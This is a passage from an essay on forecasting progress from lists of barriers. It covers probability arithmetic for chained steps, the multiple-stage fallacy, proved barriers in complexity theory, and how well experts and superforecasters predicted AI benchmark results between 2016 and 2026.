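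A person can also give a list of what is missing and a forecast date without showing how the two are connected. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an interview in which Hassabis said AI systems lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent new hypotheses. He immediately added that AGI was probably three to five years away. These statements are compatible if he expects all of the missing abilities to come quickly, though the post treats them as incongruous. But he gave no probability for any single item, so a listener can't work out what he would forecast if, say, memory turned out to be much harder than the rest.

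The last thing to ask is which result would make the forecaster drop an item. Dropping an item means concluding that the goal never needed it, not that it has been solved. Ruth might say that she would drop the step to the general case if someone proved a closely related conjecture without it. If she can't think of any such result, she may be treating a habit of her field as a necessity, or the item may be part of the goal itself and so impossible to bypass.

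*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a second post by Bouchard from the same month, is a good test case for these questions. It lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and gives a reason for each. Learning from video is hard, for instance, because video has no unit like the word, which a model can rank by likelihood, and there are too many possible next frames, pixel by pixel, to rank. Reliability is part of the goal, at least if AGI has to match human competence. Continual learning looks more like a means, and a system that performed as well without it would be a reason to take it off the list.

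The list is weaker on what would show progress on an item. Bouchard advised people to judge progress by looking at the research, and argued that a sloppy measure is worse than none. The point about measures is fair, but the advice leaves each reader to decide afterwards what counted as progress. The earlier post did contain one claim that anyone could check, that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. The original proofs that Scientific American reported count against that claim, but Bouchard had not explained in advance how much a counterexample should change the forecast.

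### The arithmetic of a list

Suppose a forecaster lists four barriers and gives each a 70% chance of falling by a certain date. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all four fall by then is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

This is not yet her forecast, because her list may be incomplete. Say she allows a 30% chance that something she hasn't listed blocks the same route. The chance that the route works is then 0.24 × 0.7, or about 17%. There may also be a bypass, a way to reach the goal without ever solving the problems on her list, and she gives that 25%. People reach the goal if the bypass works, or if it fails and the listed route works:

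0.25 + 0.75 × 0.17 = 0.38

The forecast is 38%, up from the 24% she started with. Without the bypass it would be 17%, and without the unlisted barrier 43%. If she studies one of the four barriers and raises her estimate for it from 70% to 80%, the forecast goes up by less than two points. Most of her expertise is about the four barriers, but the forecast depends more on the two numbers she knows least about.

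She also assumed that the barriers fall independently, but a rise in funding, for example, could help with all four at once. Suppose the coming years are equally likely to be good or bad for the field. If each barrier has a 90% chance of falling in good years and a 50% chance in bad years, each still has a 70% chance on average. The chance that all four fall is now the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.5⁴, or 36%.

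| How the four barriers are related | All four fall | Forecast with the unlisted barrier and the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| At least one always stays up | 0% | 25% |
| Independent | 24% | 38% |
| Good years or bad years | 36% | 44% |
| All fall or none do | 70% | 62% |

Every row is consistent with a 70% probability for each barrier. Something like the top row could happen if the barriers compete for the same few researchers, so that work on one delays work on another. Separate probabilities therefore don't determine a forecast unless the forecaster also specifies how the barriers depend on one another.

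She can do this by asking about the barriers in order. In the version with good and bad years, the first barrier has a 70% chance of falling. If it falls, that is some evidence that the years are good, so the second barrier's chance rises to 76%. The third has an 81% chance if the first two have fallen, and the fourth has an 84% chance if the first three have. Multiplying these four numbers gives 36% again. Multiplication is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

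The same arithmetic applies to very low forecasts, such as Bouchard's that the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is significantly less than 1 in 1,000. With six independent barriers, the product is 1 in 1,000 if each has about a 32% chance of falling, which is not an extreme view of any of them. It is compatible with Bouchard's remark about learning from video that "we have no idea when it will be solved". But a 1% chance of a bypass would make the total about ten times as large. A small chance of a good decade would also raise it, since a 10% chance of a decade in which each barrier has an 80% chance of falling makes the total at least 2.6%. Bouchard had other arguments too, such as the electricity that further scaling would need. Still, a list of hard problems is not enough to justify this much confidence without reasons to think that there is no way around them.

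### Too many steps and too few

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, uses this forecast as its main example of a way to make almost anything look improbable. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

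Silver's 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in August. His mistake was more likely in the last two stages. If Trump had won the first four, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the last two should have gone up, as with the fourth barrier above. According to Arbital, people who know this rule still don't adjust enough, because it is hard to imagine being that surprised. Trump also never needed the sixth stage, because he won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a fight at the convention. People also like to give middling probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, and someone who wants a lower number can always add another step.

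Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, called the method doomed and recommended never using it. One of his examples of the fallacy was a post on cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, by the blogger jefftk. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk replied that he had used conditional probabilities, had wanted cryonics to work, and saw only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to take in an imagined surprise fully, but pointed out that two supposed failures are too few to condemn a method. Businesses often estimate the share of people who will complete a series of steps by multiplying the rates for each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total.

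He is right that two cases prove little, but the business example doesn't prove much either. A company with many customers can measure the rate at each step, whereas Ruth has to judge each of her steps once, with nothing to count. His argument that listing the steps protects against the planning fallacy still applies to her, because listing them makes people think about things they would otherwise leave out.

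A long chain also magnifies tiny errors. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI by dividing the problem into a hundred separate years. She knows nothing special about any one year, so she gives humanity a 99% chance of getting through each, which implies a 63% chance of disaster within the century. If she had written 99.9%, the chance of disaster would have been under 10%, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 99% and 99.9%. Harms concluded that nobody can fall back on an outside view for each step, since dividing the problem into steps was already a kind of inside view. That is a fair objection to a default number chosen because it sounds modest, but it goes too far if someone has a real record for a step, such as how often drugs that pass one trial pass the next.

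*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* shows the dispute most clearly. It multiplied the chances of ten steps, which ranged from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. A critic called the estimate "unreasonably conjunctive" and compared it to a mistake about sums. If five quantities are each equally likely to be above or below their average, the chance that their total is above average is one half. Requiring all five to be above average gives 1/32, which ignores that a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, better software might make up for slower chips.

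One of the two authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. They agreed that the factors were strongly related, and said their 46% for producing enough chips would have been far lower if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps. That answers the complaint about independence, but not the complaint about sums unless every step is necessary. Even with perfect conditional probabilities, the product is the chance that all ten things happen, and if AGI could arrive after only nine of them, its chance is higher.

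Leaving steps out causes the opposite error. If the forecaster with four barriers has forgotten two more at 70%, the true figure for her route is 12% instead of 24%. According to the evidence on the planning fallacy, most projects go wrong this way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar inflation with alternative routes, where someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and being slightly generous about each. If five bypasses each have a 15% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 56%, not the 75% found by adding them up. It is lower still if they all depend on the same idea. According to the post, people rarely write such sums down and just remark that there are many ways it could happen, which makes the error harder to catch.

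### Barriers that mathematicians have proved

Ruth's belief that known methods can't reach the general case is a judgement. In the theory of computation, mathematicians have turned some judgements of this kind into theorems. The best-known ones concern whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A large sudoku grid is easy to check once filled in, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every grid. Such a method exists if P equals NP, but most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

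Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first of these barriers in 1975. They considered computers with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. Many proofs about computation still work if every machine gets the same oracle, and mathematicians say such proofs relativise. The three constructed one oracle with which P and NP are equal, and another with which they differ. The first is so powerful that a lucky guess gives no further advantage. The second hides a single item among exponentially many places, so a lucky guess finds it at once but a methodical search takes far too long.

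A relativising proof that P and NP differ would also have to work with the first oracle, where they are equal, so it can't be right. A relativising proof that they are equal fails in the same way with the second oracle, so no relativising proof can settle the question.

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a barrier to another approach. One way to show that P and NP differ is to find a problem in NP that needs enormous circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Mathematicians had succeeded with restricted types of circuit, usually by finding a property that no function with a small circuit has, that a fair share of all functions have, and that a computer can test for efficiently from a function's full table of values. Razborov and Rudich called such arguments natural proofs. They noticed that a property of this kind for general circuits would also distinguish truly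 random functions from the imitations that cryptographers build out of small circuits. So if good enough imitations exist, no natural proof can work for general circuits. Most experts think they do, but nobody has proved it. Their existence would imply that P and NP differ, so this barrier depends on an assumption stronger than the statement people want to prove.

These are about the best entries a list of barriers could have. Each comes with an exact reason why a class of methods fails, and better tools of the same kind won't help. Each also makes clear what getting past it would look like. For example, a proof that settles P versus NP must contain a step that fails when every machine gets an oracle, and a referee who finds no such step knows that the proof contains a mistake.

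They are much less informative about dates. Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved a major theorem about interactive proofs, in which a weak computer questions a powerful but untrustworthy one. The proof didn't relativise, so mathematicians had got past the 1975 barrier after fifteen years, but P versus NP remained open. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that the algebraic methods behind Shamir's theorem face a barrier of their own. Two years later Ryan Williams avoided all three barriers in a proof about a restricted type of circuit, but that didn't settle the question either. Someone who had treated relativisation as the only obstacle in 1975 would have been much too optimistic in 1990.

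How much a theorem like this should change a forecast depends on how much the forecast relied on the methods it rules out. Suppose that in 1974 someone gave the problem a 20% chance of being solved within twenty years, with 15 of those points resting on methods that relativise. She should have dropped the 15 points in 1975. She might then have raised the remaining 5% slightly, because researchers would stop spending time on those methods. Someone who never expected anything from such methods had little reason to change their forecast. The theorem ruled out some approaches without showing how long the others would take.

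### How open problems organise a field

Lists of open problems also influence what researchers do. Wentworth (2020) argued in *Open Problems Create Paradigms* that a good set of them can turn a scattered subject into a field with shared standards. He counted research agendas and challenges as open problems too, and thought they served to define a problem, explain why it matters and why it is hard, give newcomers somewhere to start, and bring prestige to whoever solves it.

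Defining the problem is harder than it sounds. Wentworth's standard was that anyone who understands the statement should be able to recognise a solution. If 50 researchers had to judge a proposed solution to P versus NP, they would agree once they had checked the proof. In a young field, they probably wouldn't agree on whether a proposal solved the problem, and then no forecast about the problem can have a clear resolution.

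The explanation of why a problem is hard is also the most difficult part to pass on to others. Ruby, who developed the idea with Wentworth and worked on LessWrong, described a feature of the site meant to let full-time researchers hand questions over to volunteers. It didn't work, and he thought one of the main reasons was that the context of a research question can take months to learn. Understanding barriers also takes context. An outsider can copy Ruth's list in a minute, but without her reasons he won't know what to do with it when a new paper appears.

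Another reader replied that solutions create a paradigm by bringing new concepts and methods that other people then use, while problem statements only prepare for one. He gave logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, as an exception, because he thought it had solved an important problem without leading to much further progress. For a forecaster, the question is how barriers depend on one another. If the method that removes one barrier also works on the next, the chances of removing the others should rise. Otherwise they should stay about the same.

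Wentworth pointed out that prestige goes to problems that are easy to explain, which aren't always the most valuable to solve. Researchers may therefore make quick progress on the well-known problems on a list while giving little attention to the one that determines when the goal is reached. In that case, someone who counts solved problems will be too optimistic about the date.

More recently, AI has begun to change the incentives. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compared good open problems to a resource that people are mining without replacing it. Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project had reached its potential. He worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions. If they do, the published lists will leave out the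 problems that people think are closest to being solved, and an outsider who relies on those lists will expect progress later than the people working on the problems do.

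## Do experts foresee how fast their field will move?

Ruth may know what her conjecture still needs but be badly wrong about when it will be proved. Since 2016 several groups have collected dated forecasts from people who work in a field, mostly AI, and many of those dates have now passed. Most forecasters gave a number without listing barriers, so the results are better evidence of how well experts judge the pace of their field than of whether they know what stands in its way.

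### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of experts with other forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

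Many of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three of the questions asked how well AI models would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions: MATH (mathematics competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. That happened in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved all but the hardest of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

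| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every line. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. So the evidence favours the experts by less than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios between the columns.

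The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

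The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. They were more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. We would see this pattern if people who work in a field are simply more hopeful about it than outsiders are. The AI results alone would make the experts look better informed.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and could easily be due to chance. Expertise or practice did help, since a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

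### Experts against simple rules

FRI also scored two rules that need no knowledge of any field. One is to forecast no change, and the other is to extend the current trend. Individual forecasters, expert or not, did not beat either rule.

FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is a very good forecast for both. That forecast would have done terribly on MATH. It scores well because most things don't change abruptly, so it is of little use to someone who wants to know when a field will.

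The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but none that it beat the trend. Taking the median helps when people err in different directions, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose the true value is 50 and three forecasters say 20, 45 and 90. They are off by 25 on average, but their median is off by only 5. If they say 10, 20 and 30 instead, they are off by 30 on average and so is their median. The forecasts of AI benchmarks were more like the second case.

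*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from experts, and from statistical models fitted to past costs, against the costs of energy technologies observed in 2019. The models did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. The tournament's error on hydrogen was in the opposite direction, so energy forecasters don't have a constant bias that one could correct by shifting all of their dates the same way.

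Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risks to humanity by 2100, and FRI had hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to decide whose long-run views to trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about those risks were all close to zero, with accurate forecasters spread across the whole range of opinion. Accuracy over three years may still be relevant to forecasts of 2100, but it can't settle this dispute.

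### What AI researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 replied. Respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or writing a bestseller. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

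The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45, even though the two questions sound much the same (people dispute whether they are). It also mattered whether the question fixed the probability or the year. When asked how long it would be before AI had an even chance of composing a top-forty song, the median respondent said ten years, but when asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was only 27.5%. Someone with a worked-out model would give the same answer either way, so many of these researchers were probably making up a number on the spot.

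Other differences between forecasts are also hard to explain by how well respondents knew the field. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outperform people at everything in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the date a researcher gave.

Despite this, the milestone forecasts did fairly well at first. Levermore (2023) scored them six and a half years later, counting only what AI developers had publicly achieved. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that it had reached 10, though he thought the right number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Here are some of the median forecasts, converted to dates.

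| Milestone | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Met by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | late 2021 | yes |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2036 | yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | 2036 | yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions well | 2026 | 2031 | yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2022 | no |
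| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2021 | 2026 | no |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | late 2021 | 2026 | no |

AI moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The forecasts for games may be more accurate than they look, because the survey asked when a well-funded laboratory could reach a milestone within a year if it chose to. Perhaps no such laboratory put enough effort into Angry Birds, for example.

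The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Levermore recalculated the score with all of their dates shifted. It worsened to 0.25 if they had expected everything to take 1.2 times as long, and to 0.24 if they had expected everything to happen 1.2 times sooner. He concluded that they had got the general pace about right.

A forecaster who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met, and so gave every milestone the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. The researchers did know something about which milestones were nearer, since randomly swapping their dates among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31. But confident mistakes like Angry Birds cancelled much of what they gained by telling the milestones apart. Levermore's method is a little unfair to them, because he rounded most of their probabilities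 down instead of working out the exact figure for each date. Readers who commented on his analysis also disputed some of his judgements. One argued that AI could already explain its play in a game. A different judge might also have ruled differently on several other milestones.

The forecasts for the hardest milestones now look less accurate. The typical respondent in 2016 expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal without help. The Olympiad result came nine years after the survey. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a more recent forecast, made by its author in January 2026, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. About seven months later, after dozens of reports of AI proving obscure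 theorems, the author decided that the prediction had failed, then looked more closely and found the case ambiguous. A single paper is much less than routine success, but people are already debating whether AI has achieved it, about three decades before the 2016 respondents expected routine success.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year was not very firmly based to begin with, although it was reasonable to revise it after a surprise like ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys. The date for automating all occupations also moved, from 2164 to 2116, but it was still 69 years later than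 the date for all tasks, even though many people would answer the two questions in the same way.

### Benchmark scores one year ahead

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks. The best score on one of them, MATH, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. It reached 50.3% in June 2022, so almost four years of expected progress had happened in less than one.

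The MMLU score was also higher than expected, at 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The score on a video benchmark was slightly above the forecast. The score on the fourth benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, was lower than expected, at 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

The prizes were small, about $20 per question for each participant, so perhaps the forecasters hadn't tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI. A score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had found the Hypermind forecasts for 2025 surprisingly high.

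He then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The actual score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and on MMLU it was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him. He ranked the experts from FRI's tournament next, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he placed its two groups by comparing their forecasts with Metaculus's forecasts for that year.

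The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as machine-learning researchers improving their calibration in the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for an improvement is thin, because the researchers were different in each year. Steinhardt relied on informal conversations with colleagues in the first year, and on formal forecasts from people who had chosen to enter a tournament in the second. He thought that selection and effort explained part of the difference. The experts may also have been lucky with the timing, since the jump to 50.3% came close to the deadline for the tournament's first round and they may have been more likely than the superforecasters to have heard of it. At that stage the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was a score of only 55%.

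The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI performance on five benchmarks, and some of AI's effects on the world, for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| | When people made the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
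| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
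| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was far off. They were much more accurate than the forecasts from 2021. However, the forecasters followed AI closely and expected a lot from it, so we can learn little from their forecasts about what a typical researcher would have said.

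They did much worse on revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents said they expected it to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, which it did. They had past data to extrapolate from when forecasting benchmarks, but much less when forecasting the effects of progress on them.

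Epoch AI also split the respondents by when they expected machines to outperform people at everything. Those who said 2030 or earlier gave higher benchmark forecasts, at least on FrontierMath, but over the whole survey they were no more accurate than the rest. The disagreement about 2030 is therefore hard to settle by watching scores for a year. Some people expect scores to rise quickly but still think machines will take decades to outperform people at everything, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

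### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 FRI began a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it plans to question the same people every month for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasons in writing. Because the same people keep answering, FRI will be able to see whether those who were right about one year are also right about the next. In the earlier surveys, the average could change just because different people had replied.

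Progress has already passed some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was much too low, but a few lucky solutions can look like years of progress on this benchmark. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so each is worth almost seven points and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

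In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (FRI, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

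Both cases support the same conclusion, but they aren't a fair sample. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong early, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. The forecasts on FRI's hydrogen and carbon capture questions would have looked accurate for the first two years.

The panel has since raised its expectations. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in 2040. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters had been the more cautious group in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

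### Asking what people will say

One of LEAP's questions described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. FRI asked the panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the panellists had not given the probability of each scenario.

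A post on the EA Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the whole panel will choose that scenario if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't. On average, she expects it to get 23% of the votes. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Both answer 23%, although the second expert thinks rapid progress has no chance of happening.

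One of the report's authors replied that asking what a panel will say is an established technique. It lets the organisers reward accuracy when no measurement could settle the question, as with whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities. By early December 2025, FRI had changed its report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world.

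The post also made a complaint that the correction doesn't address. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow", and the scenarios may have nudged people toward expecting more. The report's author replied that respondents could choose the best match even when none fitted well, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Without a second version of the question, nobody can tell how large any such effect was.

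LEAP's later question about AGI is better in one respect, because the answer is a real probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. But this is a forecast of a vote, and a panellist might expect AGI by 2045 and still think that her colleagues will argue about the definition until 2055. FRI's 2022 tournament has a similar question for 2030, which depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The experts gave that 9% and the superforecasters 1%, and part of the uncertainty is about what Bostrom will say.

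### Right or wrong for other reasons

A forecast can also miss because of when a result is published, even if the forecaster's picture of the field is right. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH and appeared on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the forecast. Before that, the best score was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the Hypermind forecast of 12.7% would have been somewhat too high, and people might now cite it as an example of forecasters expecting too much of AI, even though the forecasters would have understood language models just as well.

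Forecasts can also miss because the benchmark is faulty. The AI Digest respondents forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI found this puzzling because it thought their reasons for expecting rapid progress were mostly right. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, unless it passed some faulty tests by luck or because it had seen the problems in training. The faulty tests may explain more of the respondents' error than any overestimate of the models does.

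A forecast that is right for the wrong reasons is harder to notice. Steinhardt could check the reasoning behind his MATH forecast because he had published a list of possible improvements with it. He had found it easy to imagine that a better way of choosing among a model's many attempts at a problem could add 8 points. He thought a larger model and better use of training data might add a few points each, but he wasn't confident that either would happen.

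When he reviewed the result, he attributed about 11 points of the gain to a larger and better-trained model, including 2 from extra training data, which he had forgotten to consider. Another 8 came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, a variation on something he had listed. Better selection among attempts contributed nothing, because the researchers who achieved it had used training data that the rules didn't allow. His total was close to the truth partly because one improvement he had counted on didn't qualify and others were larger than he expected. Someone who saw only the date and the score could not have distinguished his forecast from one in which every item was right.

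## How have claims about decisive barriers fared?

Steinhardt could check his reasons as well as his number because he had written them down. People who say that a goal is out of reach until someone solves a certain problem usually record less that can be checked. Years later, critics call the claim a blunder and admirers call it foresight, sometimes quoting the same sentence. It helps to agree on the possible verdicts before judging such claims.

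| Verdict | What happened | Example, for Ruth's step to the general case |
|---|---|---|
| Solved directly | Someone solved the named problem, and this opened the way to the goal | A new idea makes the step possible, and a proof follows |
| Bypassed | People reached the goal, but the named problem is still unsolved | Someone finds a proof that never uses the special case |
| Irrelevant | The named problem never blocked the route | An old method already covered the general case, but nobody had tried it |
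| Still standing | Nobody has solved the problem or reached the goal | The conjecture is still open |
| Too vague | People can't agree on what would count | Ruth had only said that the field needed "deeper understanding" |

Ruth's model of the problem gains support if someone solves the barrier directly, even thirty years before she expected, but a bypass counts against it even if her date was about right. A claim that still stands is weak support unless she said how long it would stand. Many claims have several parts that need to be judged separately, and the original wording matters because both friends and critics tend to change it later.

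### Hilbert's three problems

Around 1920 the German mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture in which he compared three unsolved problems. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Fermat's last theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. The last problem was to prove that 2^√2 is transcendental, which means that it doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. (√2 itself isn't transcendental, because it solves x² = 2.)

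Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended the lecture as a student, later recalled Hilbert saying that he himself might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's theorem, and that nobody there would live to see the third problem solved.

Rodion Kuzmin solved the third problem in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive, by extending a method that Aleksandr Gelfond had published the year before. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's theorem in 1993 and repaired a gap in it the following year. The Riemann hypothesis is still open, so the order was the reverse of what Hilbert predicted.

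This story is weak evidence. Three problems can be solved in six different orders, so someone who ranked them at random would get the order exactly backwards one time in six. The story also depends on Siegel's memory, and people might not have repeated it if Hilbert had been only partly wrong.

Hilbert also ranked the problems by difficulty without naming a barrier for any of them, at least in Siegel's account. In 1920 he could hardly have named the right one for Fermat's theorem. Wiles proved the theorem by proving part of a conjecture about elliptic curves that dates from the 1950s, and nobody knew that the conjecture implied Fermat's theorem until Ken Ribet proved it in 1986.

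### Minsky and Papert's theorems and their hunch

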